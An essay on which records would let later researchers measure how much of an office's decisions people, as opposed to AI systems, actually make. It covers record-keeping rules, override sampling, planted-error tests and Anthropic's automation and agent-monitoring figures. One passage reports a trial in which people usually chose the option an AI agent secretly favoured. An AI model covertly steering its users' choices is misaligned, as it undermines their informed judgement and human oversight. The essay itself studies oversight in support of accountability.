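Headcounts, budgets, purchases and organization charts tend to survive because agencies need them to justify their spending. In the 1960s, the head of the IRS had to go before senators to defend a plan to redraw the agency's regions. The Senate Finance Committee's *Administrative Changes in Field Structure of Internal Revenue Service* prints his exhibits, which include the number of returns filed in each region in 1962, the expected savings in floor space and the Omaha headquarters' long-distance telephone expenses.

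Printing also helps, because it puts copies in more places. The online copy of Weinberg, for example, has the stamp of a teachers' college library in Iowa. Printed reports often also include some metadata. The IRS's *1963 annual report* (1963) opens with a note that its figures for "1963" cover the year ending 30 June, which anyone comparing them with calendar-year figures needs to know.

Some of these series are very long. The IRS has tracked the cost of collecting $100 in tax since 1951, and *A Historical Overview of the Computerization of the Internal Revenue Service* reports that it fell from 49 cents that year to 33 cents in 2021. The paper credits technology with much of the agency's efficiency, which may be right, but the ratio alone can't prove it. If tax revenue doubled and the agency's costs rose by 35%, the cost per $100 would also fall from 49 to 33 cents, even without computers.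 The ratio also doesn't measure how many of the decisions behind the revenue came from people.

Records of how staff handled individual cases are less likely to survive. Offices throw out old working instructions when they update them, and the appraisal rules described earlier let US agencies discard many task lists and checking printouts once they have served their purpose.

Old program code can also be lost, because an office no longer needs it once a new version works. The IRS wrote its early programs in assembly language, which is specific to one type of computer, and the National Academies advised that moving to new machines would at the very least mean modifying them to suit another language, COBOL. Yet for a system-level bureaucracy, the code is the closest thing to a record of how it decided cases. For example, a historian could not have learned from the published law how the Dutch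 system treated travel expenses.

Researchers can tell that an official rejected the computer's proposal only if the system stored both the proposal and the final decision. If it stored only the decision, an override looks the same as an acceptance. The time an official spent on each case is also missing unless the software logged when the official opened and closed the file.

### Could anyone have measured the human share?

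Weinberg counted employees, and Bovens and Zouridis described stages of computerization, but none of them measured what share of decisions people made. That share would have been easy to estimate for the first and last stages of Dutch student grants. People made nearly all the decisions before the mid-1960s. After 1986, they assessed only the applications that led to objections, so dividing the number of objections by the number of applications would give a good estimate.

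The middle stage, in which the computer proposes decisions and officials accept or change them, is the hardest to measure. Suppose the computer proposes 100,000 decisions in a year, and officials accept 99,400 and change 600. Officials made all of the decisions if we count signatures, but only 0.6% of them if we count changes. Neither figure is satisfactory, because an official who reads a file carefully and agrees with the computer has also made a decision, while one who signs without reading has not.

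The number of changes doesn't show how carefully officials checked, either. If they change only proposals that are wrong, then:

share changed = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that officials catch

Officials would make 600 changes if the computer were wrong in 0.6% of cases and they caught every error, or if it were wrong in 6% and they caught only one error in ten. The trappers' records have the same problem, since a small catch can mean few mice or poor trapping.

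Rechecking the files would distinguish between the two explanations. If experts decided a random sample of 1,000 accepted cases again without seeing the earlier result, they should find no errors under the first explanation and about 54 under the second (5,400 missed errors among 99,400 accepted cases). The test works best for clear mistakes, such as the wrong parental income. Where the law leaves room for judgement, two careful officials may disagree without either being wrong.

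Historians could run this test decades later if an archive had kept a random sample of case files, the computer's proposals and the rules in force at the time. The files would also have to contain everything the official had relied on. For example, the head of department who refused a grant because of a car may not have mentioned the car in the file. A list of the systems an agency used, such as the AI inventories that some governments now publish, would not be enough.

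## What is now recorded about human and AI roles in decisions

A researcher in 2050 who wants to recheck decisions made in 2026 will need the AI systems' proposals as well as the case files. In US federal agencies, whether those proposals survive depends largely on NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent to agencies in a memo on 21 August 2026. The guidance sets out when a prompt, an AI system's answer or a log of its use counts as a federal record. Agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule.

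### When AI material becomes a record

Using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. By law, a record is something an agency makes or receives in its work and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of what it did or for the information in it. An answer that stays on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude may not qualify because the agency never "received" it. It is more likely to be a record if staff save it in an agency system, send it to colleagues or rely on it in a decision.

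NARA gives the example of an employee who asks an AI system about possible topics for a paper, then changes her assignment and never uses the answers. The answers are probably not records, even if she turned on the audit trail that logs her queries and the results. But an office that uses AI to search for documents the public has requested may decide it must keep its prompts in the case file, because it may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration.

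How long an agency keeps an AI-written record depends on the type of document, so an email follows the retention schedule for emails and a report follows the one for reports. In NARA's words, "the fact that AI was used is secondary". This is a sensible storage rule, since AI authorship doesn't make a report less important. But a reader cannot tell from a report's schedule whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

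### What would survive of a benefits letter

Suppose the AI system at the invented benefits office recommends refusing a claim and drafts the refusal letter, and an official signs it. The table shows how the office would probably treat each item under the memo and the existing schedules.

| Item | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Signed letter and claim file | Keep for seven years, under the office's own schedule |
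| AI recommendation that the official relied on | Keep as evidence of the decision |
| Draft with the official's comments or major changes | Keep if it shows reasoning that the final letter leaves out |
| Draft that the official accepted unchanged | Destroy once the letter exists |
| Prompt saved in the office's system and used for the case | Treat as a record, though perhaps a short-lived one |
| Log of when the official opened and signed the file | Not a record unless the office uses it, for example in an investigation |
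| Commercial AI model | Not a record |

The memo's protection for material used in decisions is valuable, but its short definition of an intermediary record weakens that protection. The memo describes such a record as one used to create a later record, and lets agencies destroy it once the later one exists. It omits the exception in NARA's own schedule for evidence of decision-making, so a records officer who read only the memo could destroy AI recommendations that the schedule protects.

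Even an office that followed every rule could keep a misleading selection of drafts. NARA's guidance on the schedule lets offices destroy drafts that have no substantial changes or comments. Suppose officials heavily correct 200 AI-drafted letters in a year and sign another 9,800 unchanged. An auditor a few years later would find only the 200 corrected drafts, and it would look as if officials had corrected everything the AI system wrote, when they had corrected only 2% of the letters. The other 9,800 would look just like letters that officials had written themselves.

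The surviving logs would be unrepresentative too. NARA gives the example of an audit trail that becomes a record when a security department saves it to investigate an employee. Researchers might therefore find detailed logs of suspected misconduct but nothing about an ordinary day when an official signed forty letters an hour.

Some agencies also set deadlines for destroying records. The Department of Energy tells its staff to destroy transitory records by the time they are 180 days old. This would include prompts if an office there classed them as transitory.

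Records about the AI system itself are better protected. Contracts, test results, evaluations and any code that the agency wrote or commissioned are likely to be federal records. Researchers might therefore learn what system the office bought and how well it performed in tests, but the agency has no duty to preserve a commercial model for them to rerun. The general schedules do not yet cover AI policies or training data. For now, this gap protects those records, because an agency cannot legally destroy them without its own schedule for them.

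### Labels for unreviewed text

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* requires agencies to keep a routine financial report for the same length of time whether or not AI wrote it. Agencies can usually destroy rough AI drafts and the prompts used to produce them.

Australia goes further when people do little or no checking. If an official accepts AI text as final without reviewing it, the record's metadata should state that AI generated the text and that nobody has confirmed it. The American letters would lack this information. But the Australian labels depend on officials admitting that they did not check, and someone who has skimmed a letter before signing it will probably count that as a review. The labels are therefore likely to understate how much text nobody read properly.

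The Australian guidance is also stricter about systems that make decisions with minimal oversight. Agencies should save each decision or recommendation, and may need to save the prompts and source material. If they cannot keep the inputs they need as evidence, they should reconsider whether to use AI for that task.

The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) tells the state's public bodies to put a notice on documents generated with AI. A notice shows that AI was involved but not how much, so a letter in which AI tidied one paragraph could have the same notice as one AI wrote entirely. Bodies covered by the state's privacy law must also keep key records when an automated process uses personal information to make significant decisions about people.

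### Lists of systems

US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. NARA's lists 14 uses, of which four are in operation, six are pilots and four are planned. The table on its website gives the name, purpose, status and technique of each. One row covers Google's Gemini assistant across the agency's email, documents, spreadsheets and meetings, so a tool that can help draft almost anything the agency writes gets the same space as one for finding records about Amelia Earhart's last flight. Another row describes a planned pilot to find and redact documents requested by the public, but doesn't list who would approve the redactions.

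NARA at least keeps a separate inventory for each year, so readers can see when a use first appeared. Other public statements are edited in place. The National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* has changed three times since an outside website began tracking it in November 2025. The version dated July 2025 ruled out AI in external services and advice to the public, while the version dated January 2026 ruled it out in "any decision-making processes or public interaction". By the latest change, on 1 May 2026, "ideation" was no longer in the list of main uses, but the statement still had its January date.

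These edits are small, but a reader with only the current page would assume the text had not changed since January. A weather station that keeps only the latest map of its surroundings has the same problem, but here someone else saved the earlier versions of the page.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closer to describing decision roles. It applies to central government departments and some other public bodies, and covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with them directly. These bodies fill in a template describing how the tool fits into the decision, what people decide or review, and how someone can appeal. However, they describe how the process is meant to work, so a statement that an official reviews every recommendation could stay on the website unchanged even if the average review time fell from ten minutes to ten seconds.

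### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for benefits. These systems must log events automatically, and the people overseeing them must be able to disregard, override or reverse their output.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

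Even then, the logs may show little about the people involved. The Act requires that someone can overrule the system, but it generally doesn't require the log to show whether anyone did. An exception is systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must normally verify each match, and the logs must identify who verified it.

The logs may not last long either. Companies that supply high-risk systems and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An office could delete a December 2027 log in June 2028. Suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so records of how a system was designed may still exist years after the records of how people used it have been deleted.

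The next table shows which decision roles each kind of record captures.

| Record | Who proposed? | Who decided? | Who could reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US case file under the NARA memo | Only if the AI output survives | Shows who signed | Only if the file mentions appeals |
| Australian case file under the national guidance | Yes, if the official relied on AI output | Shows who signed, and should label unreviewed text | Not specifically |
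| NARA's online AI inventory | Names the system but not the cases | No | No |
| UK transparency record | Yes, as designed | Yes, as designed | Yes, as designed |
| EU AI Act log | Probably | Names the people who checked only for remote identification | The power must exist, but its use may go unrecorded |

An archive would need to combine at least two of these. The UK record describes who was supposed to check a decision, and a log or case file could help show whether they did.

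### A survey question that changed

Surveys can cover far more organisations than case files can, but one of the main American series on AI already has a break in it because its question changed. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered the use of AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then broadened it to any business function, and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%. A bakery that used AI only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no before the change and yes after it.

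The share answering yes to the new question rose by about a fifth within eight months, to about 22%. Comparing that figure with the 10% from the old wording would wrongly suggest that AI use had more than doubled.

The jump from 10% to 18% does not by itself show how to convert earlier values to the new definition. An earlier value of 5% becomes 9% if multiplied by 18/10, but 13% if the eight-point difference is added. Part of the jump may also be real growth between the two surveys. Asking the same businesses both questions for several months would separate the effect of the wording from real growth, much as climatologists run two thermometers side by side.

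To keep the series usable, the bureau would need to preserve both wordings, the examples of AI it gave respondents and the date of the change. Anonymised answers from individual businesses would help even more, because researchers could look at businesses that answered both versions.

The survey would still show little about the roles of people and AI in decisions, because it counts a company as an AI user whether one employee uses a chatbot to polish emails or an AI system approves every loan.

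### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a measure that comes much closer to capturing decision roles, though only for its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. On the company's R&D Automation Index, the share of this work that Claude "leads" was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

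The index uses a 0-to-5 scale from the research group Epoch AI, where 0 means no AI involvement and 5 means no human involvement. Raj explains levels 3 and 4 in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

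According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI use.

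*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the chart of the index goes back to August 2025. The earlier values therefore presumably rest on a list of tasks from July 2026, which could distort them. For example, if staff had labelled data by hand in 2025 but stopped before July 2026, the list would omit that work, and the share of work led by AI in 2025 would look too high.

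The index depends heavily on the boundary between levels 3 and 4. In August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and 26% was at level 4, so at least 64% must have been at level 3. If a newer Claude model rated one in ten of those level 3 tasks as level 4, the index would rise by more than six points without any change in how people worked. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

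Anthropic could guard against this by saving the evidence for a fixed set of tasks and having both the old and new models rate it whenever the rater changes. Human experts should also rate a sample, because two Claude models might share a bias. Later readers would also need the task list, the rater's instructions and the weight given to each task. The weights matter because if AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those takes an hour while the other 74 each take a day, AI leads 26% of the tasks but a much smaller share of the working time.

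Comparing companies would require a shared list of tasks. Anthropic's list covers the work its staff happened to be doing, so another company could apply the same scale to quite different tasks and get a figure that only looked comparable. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

### Who checks the agents

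Level 4 combines several decision roles, because a person who "supervises" might check every result or hardly any. According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions analysed that month, it must have blocked at least 21,000.

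A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts, or one to two in every thousand, and passed about 50 of those to people. These figures imply a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts, of which the system sent people roughly one in every one to two million. People may have checked a larger share than this, because the staff who assigned the work may have read many more transcripts. Still, the figures show that software did nearly all the routine monitoring, which readers could not have learned from the 26% figure alone.

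Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) still cited the August figure in mid-October. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down, so readers of later figures would need to know about any such agreement.

The most important newer evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated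 that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

These figures measure different things, and the twelvefold gain is the weakest evidence. It comes from informal polls and interviews, and people struggle to judge how long work would have taken without tools they now use every day. The estimate could still be partly true even though progress only doubled, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments. A historian who had only the polls would probably overestimate how much AI had changed the company's progress.

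Outsiders cannot yet check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so later readers will know what is missing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

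## Which records of human decision-making to preserve now

Few benefits offices will get an outside assessment like METR's of Anthropic, but an office could still leave later researchers a usable baseline by setting aside the right records before it hands more of its work to AI. It already has most of these records and only needs to stop discarding them.

### A package for one office

The table lists nine kinds of record that the invented benefits office could keep. These are suggestions drawn from the earlier cases, not a published standard, and nobody has tested them as a set.

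| Record | Later question | Case that shows its worth |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations of authority, which state who may decide, sign or reverse | Who was allowed to refuse a claim? | Dutch grants officers, who stayed formally responsible while the computer proposed each decision |
| Staff numbers by grade, with a description of the work | How many people handled claims, and what did they do? | British women programmers in grades classed as routine |
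| Every version of the working instructions | What did officials have to check? | The Home Office's 2006 instruction on proof of residence |
| Blank forms | What could the office know about a claimant? | The printed Japanese log sheets, which showed how sailors should take a sea temperature |
| Software versions and settings | Did the claims change, or only the program? | The punch cards that lost the tenths of a degree |
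| Random sample of complete case files | Would a careful official reach the same decision? | The court-ordered sample of FBI files |
| Time per case | Could anyone have read the file? | The cod schooners' logs, where a catch means little without the days spent fishing |
| Override and reversal rates, with the counts behind them | How often did people change the result? | Grinnell's nightly trapping records, which let biologists estimate what his teams had missed |
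| Staff interviews | What did people do that no form recorded? | The older fishers of the Gulf of California |

A complete case file includes the evidence, the recommendation, who or what made it, who changed it, and how any appeal ended. The office should write down what it counted as an override that year, because a later manager may count differently.

The records should cover a full year, in case claims vary with the season. That year should end before the office starts preparing for a new system, because preparations alone can reduce hiring, as they did in American offices in the 1950s.

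An office that has the resources for only part of the package should start with the case files, the timings and the interviews, because nobody can recover a deleted recommendation or interview an official who has died. Staff numbers and delegations can wait, since they often survive in budgets and published rules.

### What others have proposed

Most published proposals concern AI companies rather than government offices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists 14 measures for tracking how far these companies have automated their research. Several resemble items in the table, such as headcount, how researchers divide their time, and a list of the actions AI systems may take with each level of human approval.

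It also suggests a short survey whenever managers sign off a major decision, such as training a new model. The survey would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A benefits office could ask its officials the same questions about a sample of claims. The paper warns that people may understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

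In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people and to report any that an AI agent made anyway. They also suggest planting flawed AI proposals and publishing the share that people override. They work for Apollo Research, which already runs tests of this kind on AI monitoring systems and could gain work if regulators adopted the idea, though that doesn't make the idea a bad one.

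For companies in general, *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) includes a question about the share of recurring decisions that AI recommends or makes. Two consecutive answers are "10–30% AI recommended; human approval required" and "30–55% automated with human override capability". Each answer combines the share of decisions involving AI with the type of human control, so a company where AI recommends 60% of decisions and people approve every one fits neither. A company that goes from automating 31% of its decisions to 54% would give the same answer both times.

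Archivists have begun to ask similar questions. Miller asks in *Beyond Capture* whether keeping an organisation's communications is enough to hold anyone accountable for its decisions.

The measures for companies mostly produce summary figures. The main addition in the benefits office's package is the sample of case files, which researchers can count again when a definition changes.

### How many case files to keep

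Suppose officials now overturn 5% of recommendations, and a researcher wants to be able to detect a fall to 3%. The number of cases needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so it gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, so it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 1,500 cases in each period. The first sample would contain about 75 overturned recommendations and the second about 45.

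The rarer overrides are, the more cases the comparison takes. Each row below shows a fall of two-fifths.

| Fall in override rate | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 20% to 12% | 330 |
| 10% to 6% | 720 |
| 5% to 3% | 1,500 |
| 1% to 0.6% | 7,800 |

Archivists kept 500 files from each of the FBI's largest low-value classes. Comparing two samples of that size would detect a fall from 5% to 3% in the share of files with some feature only a little over a third of the time.

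If the software records every override, the office can count them all and use the sample mainly to let experts recheck the decisions. The calculated sample size applies only to the kind of case being counted, so detecting the same change among refusals requires 1,500 refusals. An office that refuses a fifth of claims would have to keep 7,500 randomly chosen files to get that many, so it should sample refusals separately.

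Archivists should draw the files from the whole year's list. Taking 50 files from each of 30 officials would be easier, but decisions by the same official tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.02, the required number of files rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, to about 3,000.

### Running both procedures on the same claims

Before the office changes its procedure, it should run the old and new versions side by side on the same claims, as climatologists do when they replace thermometers. Otherwise a change in the claims, such as a wave of applications after a factory closes, could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

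Using the same claims also makes small differences easier to detect. In this invented trial, officials decide 1,000 claims by each procedure.

| | New procedure refuses | New procedure grants |
|---|---|---|
| Old procedure refuses | 180 | 20 |
| Old procedure grants | 50 | 750 |

The old procedure refuses 20% of claims and the new one 23%. If these figures came from two separate groups of 1,000 claims, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Here the two procedures cover the same 1,000 claims and disagree on only 70, of which the new one refuses 50. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. The office can also read those 70 files to find out why the results differ.

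Some disagreement comes from differences between officials rather than between procedures. The office should therefore have two officials decide the same few hundred claims under the old procedure, to see how often they differ. Officials using the old procedure must not see the AI recommendation, and the office has to settle in advance which decision it will send to the claimant.

Having staff decide each case only once takes less work. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection with a sample of 4,681, researchers randomly chose the families for which staff could consult a risk score. This design allows a fair comparison between the two groups, but it cannot show how the same case would have been decided under the other procedure. Staff used the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. This figure is also worth recording, because a tool can't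 directly influence staff who don't open it.

### When the signature stays and the influence goes

The strongest reason to doubt the whole package is that the office's records may still show people making decisions long after they have stopped. Delegations would still name the official, and every letter would still have a signature.

Economists have studied the same problem between managers and staff. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information, and it tends to pass to subordinates when their superior is overloaded or has to decide urgently. An official who has to sign forty letters an hour is in the position of the overloaded superior, and the software is in the position of the subordinate.

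From 2014, for example, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider the decision, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned it.

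That national figure covered very different practices. In many areas the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. If a clerk did this by changing an interview answer until the computer gave a different result, the records would show no override. The office should therefore save changes to the inputs as well as to the decision.

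### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Experiments on human review give mixed results. In one of the clearest, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives the share of mammograms that readers scored correctly:

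| Readers' experience | Correct suggestion or none misleading them | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists miss errors at work.

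People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studied reviews of court cases that defendants had not contested. Reviewers caught most of the AI's incorrect recommendations. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement, and working with it generally improved their results.

The difference may lie in how easily people could check the answer. A reviewer can check a legal requirement against the documents, but reading a mammogram involves judging a faint shape. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Staff at a benefits office might therefore catch most errors about a claimant's income but few about whether someone is fit to work, so the office should record the two separately.

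Choices between reasonable options are even harder to test. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone can't show how much the agent changed their minds.

AI companies have published little about their own reviewers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside testers have planted failures to see what automated monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

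### Better measures of influence

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. Forty letters an hour leaves 90 seconds for each, which is good evidence that nobody read a thirty-page file. A long review time is much weaker evidence that anyone did, because an official may leave a file open while doing something else.

A record of which documents the official opened would help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When told that only 3% did, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the result is only weak evidence about people, but it shows how misplaced trust can reduce checking.

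Planted errors help show whether a low override rate reflects good recommendations or careless officials. Suppose officials change 0.6% of real recommendations and catch 20 of 200 planted errors, or 10%. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, and officials change only wrong recommendations, about 6% of real recommendations are wrong. The margin of error on the catch rate is about 4 percentage points, so the share of wrong recommendations could be from about 4% to 10%.

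Such tests are routine elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security adds images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they don't know. The benefits office could use invented claimants, as long as it stopped the letters before they went out. It should also count how often officials reject correct recommendations, because an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

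Planted errors have to be clear-cut, so they can't show who controls the matters of judgement. For those, the office could withhold the AI recommendation on one claim in 20 until the official has recorded a provisional decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a related calculation for comparing people who receive advice with people who don't:

acceptance rate = (share agreeing with the AI when advised − share agreeing when not advised) / share disagreeing when not advised

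If 60% of unadvised officials agree with the AI and 90% of advised officials do, the rate is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. The paper calculates it separately for correct and incorrect advice. Officials who accept both kinds equally often are probably not judging the advice on its merits.

Planted errors and withheld recommendations measure influence better than signatures, times or override rates do, but they cost more and interrupt the work. It seems sensible to log times and overrides continuously and repeat the tests every year, because influence can change in either direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first followed a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

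People may still influence decisions even if the test score is poor, because someone writes the eligibility rules and chooses the software's settings. In a highly automated office, those choices may matter more than any signature on a decision, so the instructions, delegations and software versions belong in the package.

### Cost, staff and changed behaviour

Keeping the files costs little. Rereading 1,500 files at half an hour each would take one person about 20 weeks, but nobody has to do it now. The side-by-side trial is more expensive because officials decide each claim twice, so the office should reserve it for major changes.

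Staff have good reason to worry about surveillance, because a manager could use the timings to discipline slow officials, which would punish the people who read the files. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes software that could sort the activities on a researcher's screen, and acknowledges the privacy concerns this raises. The benefits office needs only the times when an official opened and closed each document. It can replace names with codes and store the list matching codes to names outside the office. Replacing names with codes is the kind of safeguard that Article 89 of the GDPR calls for.

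People may also behave differently when they know they are being recorded. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on workers' image concerns, found that the treated group relied less on AI advice than the comparison group. To match the two groups, the researchers had to overrule 14% of the AI recommendations that the comparison group had accepted. A short, well-advertised study could therefore make officials look more independent of AI than they are. Year-round logs are less likely to have this effect, and the office can compare them with any logs from before the study.

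Planted errors present a similar problem, because officials who suspect a test will probably look harder. People searching for something also tend to miss it more often when it is rare. If the office planted errors in a tenth of its files, errors would be unusually common, and the office would probably overestimate how many real ones officials catch. Planting 200 errors among 20,000 claims would be closer to ordinary working conditions.

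Officials are likely to game a figure once managers reward it. If managers wanted more overrides, officials could change a date or a comma in every letter. Recording what changed would expose this, but it would be better to keep the figures out of performance reviews. Officials who have to finish a set number of cases already face the opposite pressure, to override less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the system must not harm officials' careers under such targets, so the office should save its targets along with its instructions.

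Many offices have already automated part of the work, so it is too late to record a fully human procedure there. They can still record how they work now and date the record accurately. They can also ask experienced officials to decide a sample of claims without the software while they still know how. Interviews with retired staff would help, though judging by the Queensland fishers' memories, questions about particular cases may work better than questions about typical days.

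A final difficulty is deciding how much change from the baseline is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this issue about the measures proposed for AI companies, and notes that reviews of past defects reveal problems late. The office could agree in advance, for example, to stop adding automation if officials catch fewer than half of the planted errors. Any threshold would be partly arbitrary, but if managers choose it after seeing the results, they can easily pick one the office has already met.

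An office that wants to drop human review altogether can use a simpler calculation. If the AI's true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* therefore recommends about 3/q error-free audits before anyone claims that a task needs no review. An office that tolerates errors in 1% of claims would need about 300 checked cases with no errors, and a separate 300 for each kind of claim.

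### Who should hold the archive

| Holder | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Has the records and the staff who understand them | May choose what outsiders see, as the FBI did |
| National archives | Has a legal duty to preserve records | May receive them decades late, or reject routine files |
| Statistical office | Can protect personal data and publish yearly figures | May keep the numbers but not the files behind them |
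| Independent trust | Does not answer to the agency | Needs secure funding and a legal right to the records |

The agency has to create the records, but it should not be the only one keeping them. Pistillo and colleagues argue that outsiders should examine what AI companies report, and doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. They note that during METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. A trust that relied on an agency's goodwill could face the same problem.

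National archives seem the best main holder because they have a legal duty to preserve records and experience doing it. Their rules would need to change where, as in the US, agencies usually hold permanent records for decades before transferring them. The National Archives of Australia already expects agencies to manage AI-generated records so that they preserve evidence of decision-making, but an agency still controls any copy it keeps. The benefits office should send its sample to the archives every year, sealed if necessary.

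The statistical office could use the same files to publish override rates, review times and test results each year, so people would not have to wait decades to notice a change. Whenever a definition changes, the office should keep the old one and calculate the figures both ways for a year.

An independent trust could help researchers check whether files have been altered, without holding any personal data. The archives would calculate a checksum for each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, and give the trust a copy of the code. A researcher could later recalculate the checksum and compare it with the trust's copy. The trust could not restore a missing file, so the archives would also need to keep a second copy of each file in another building.
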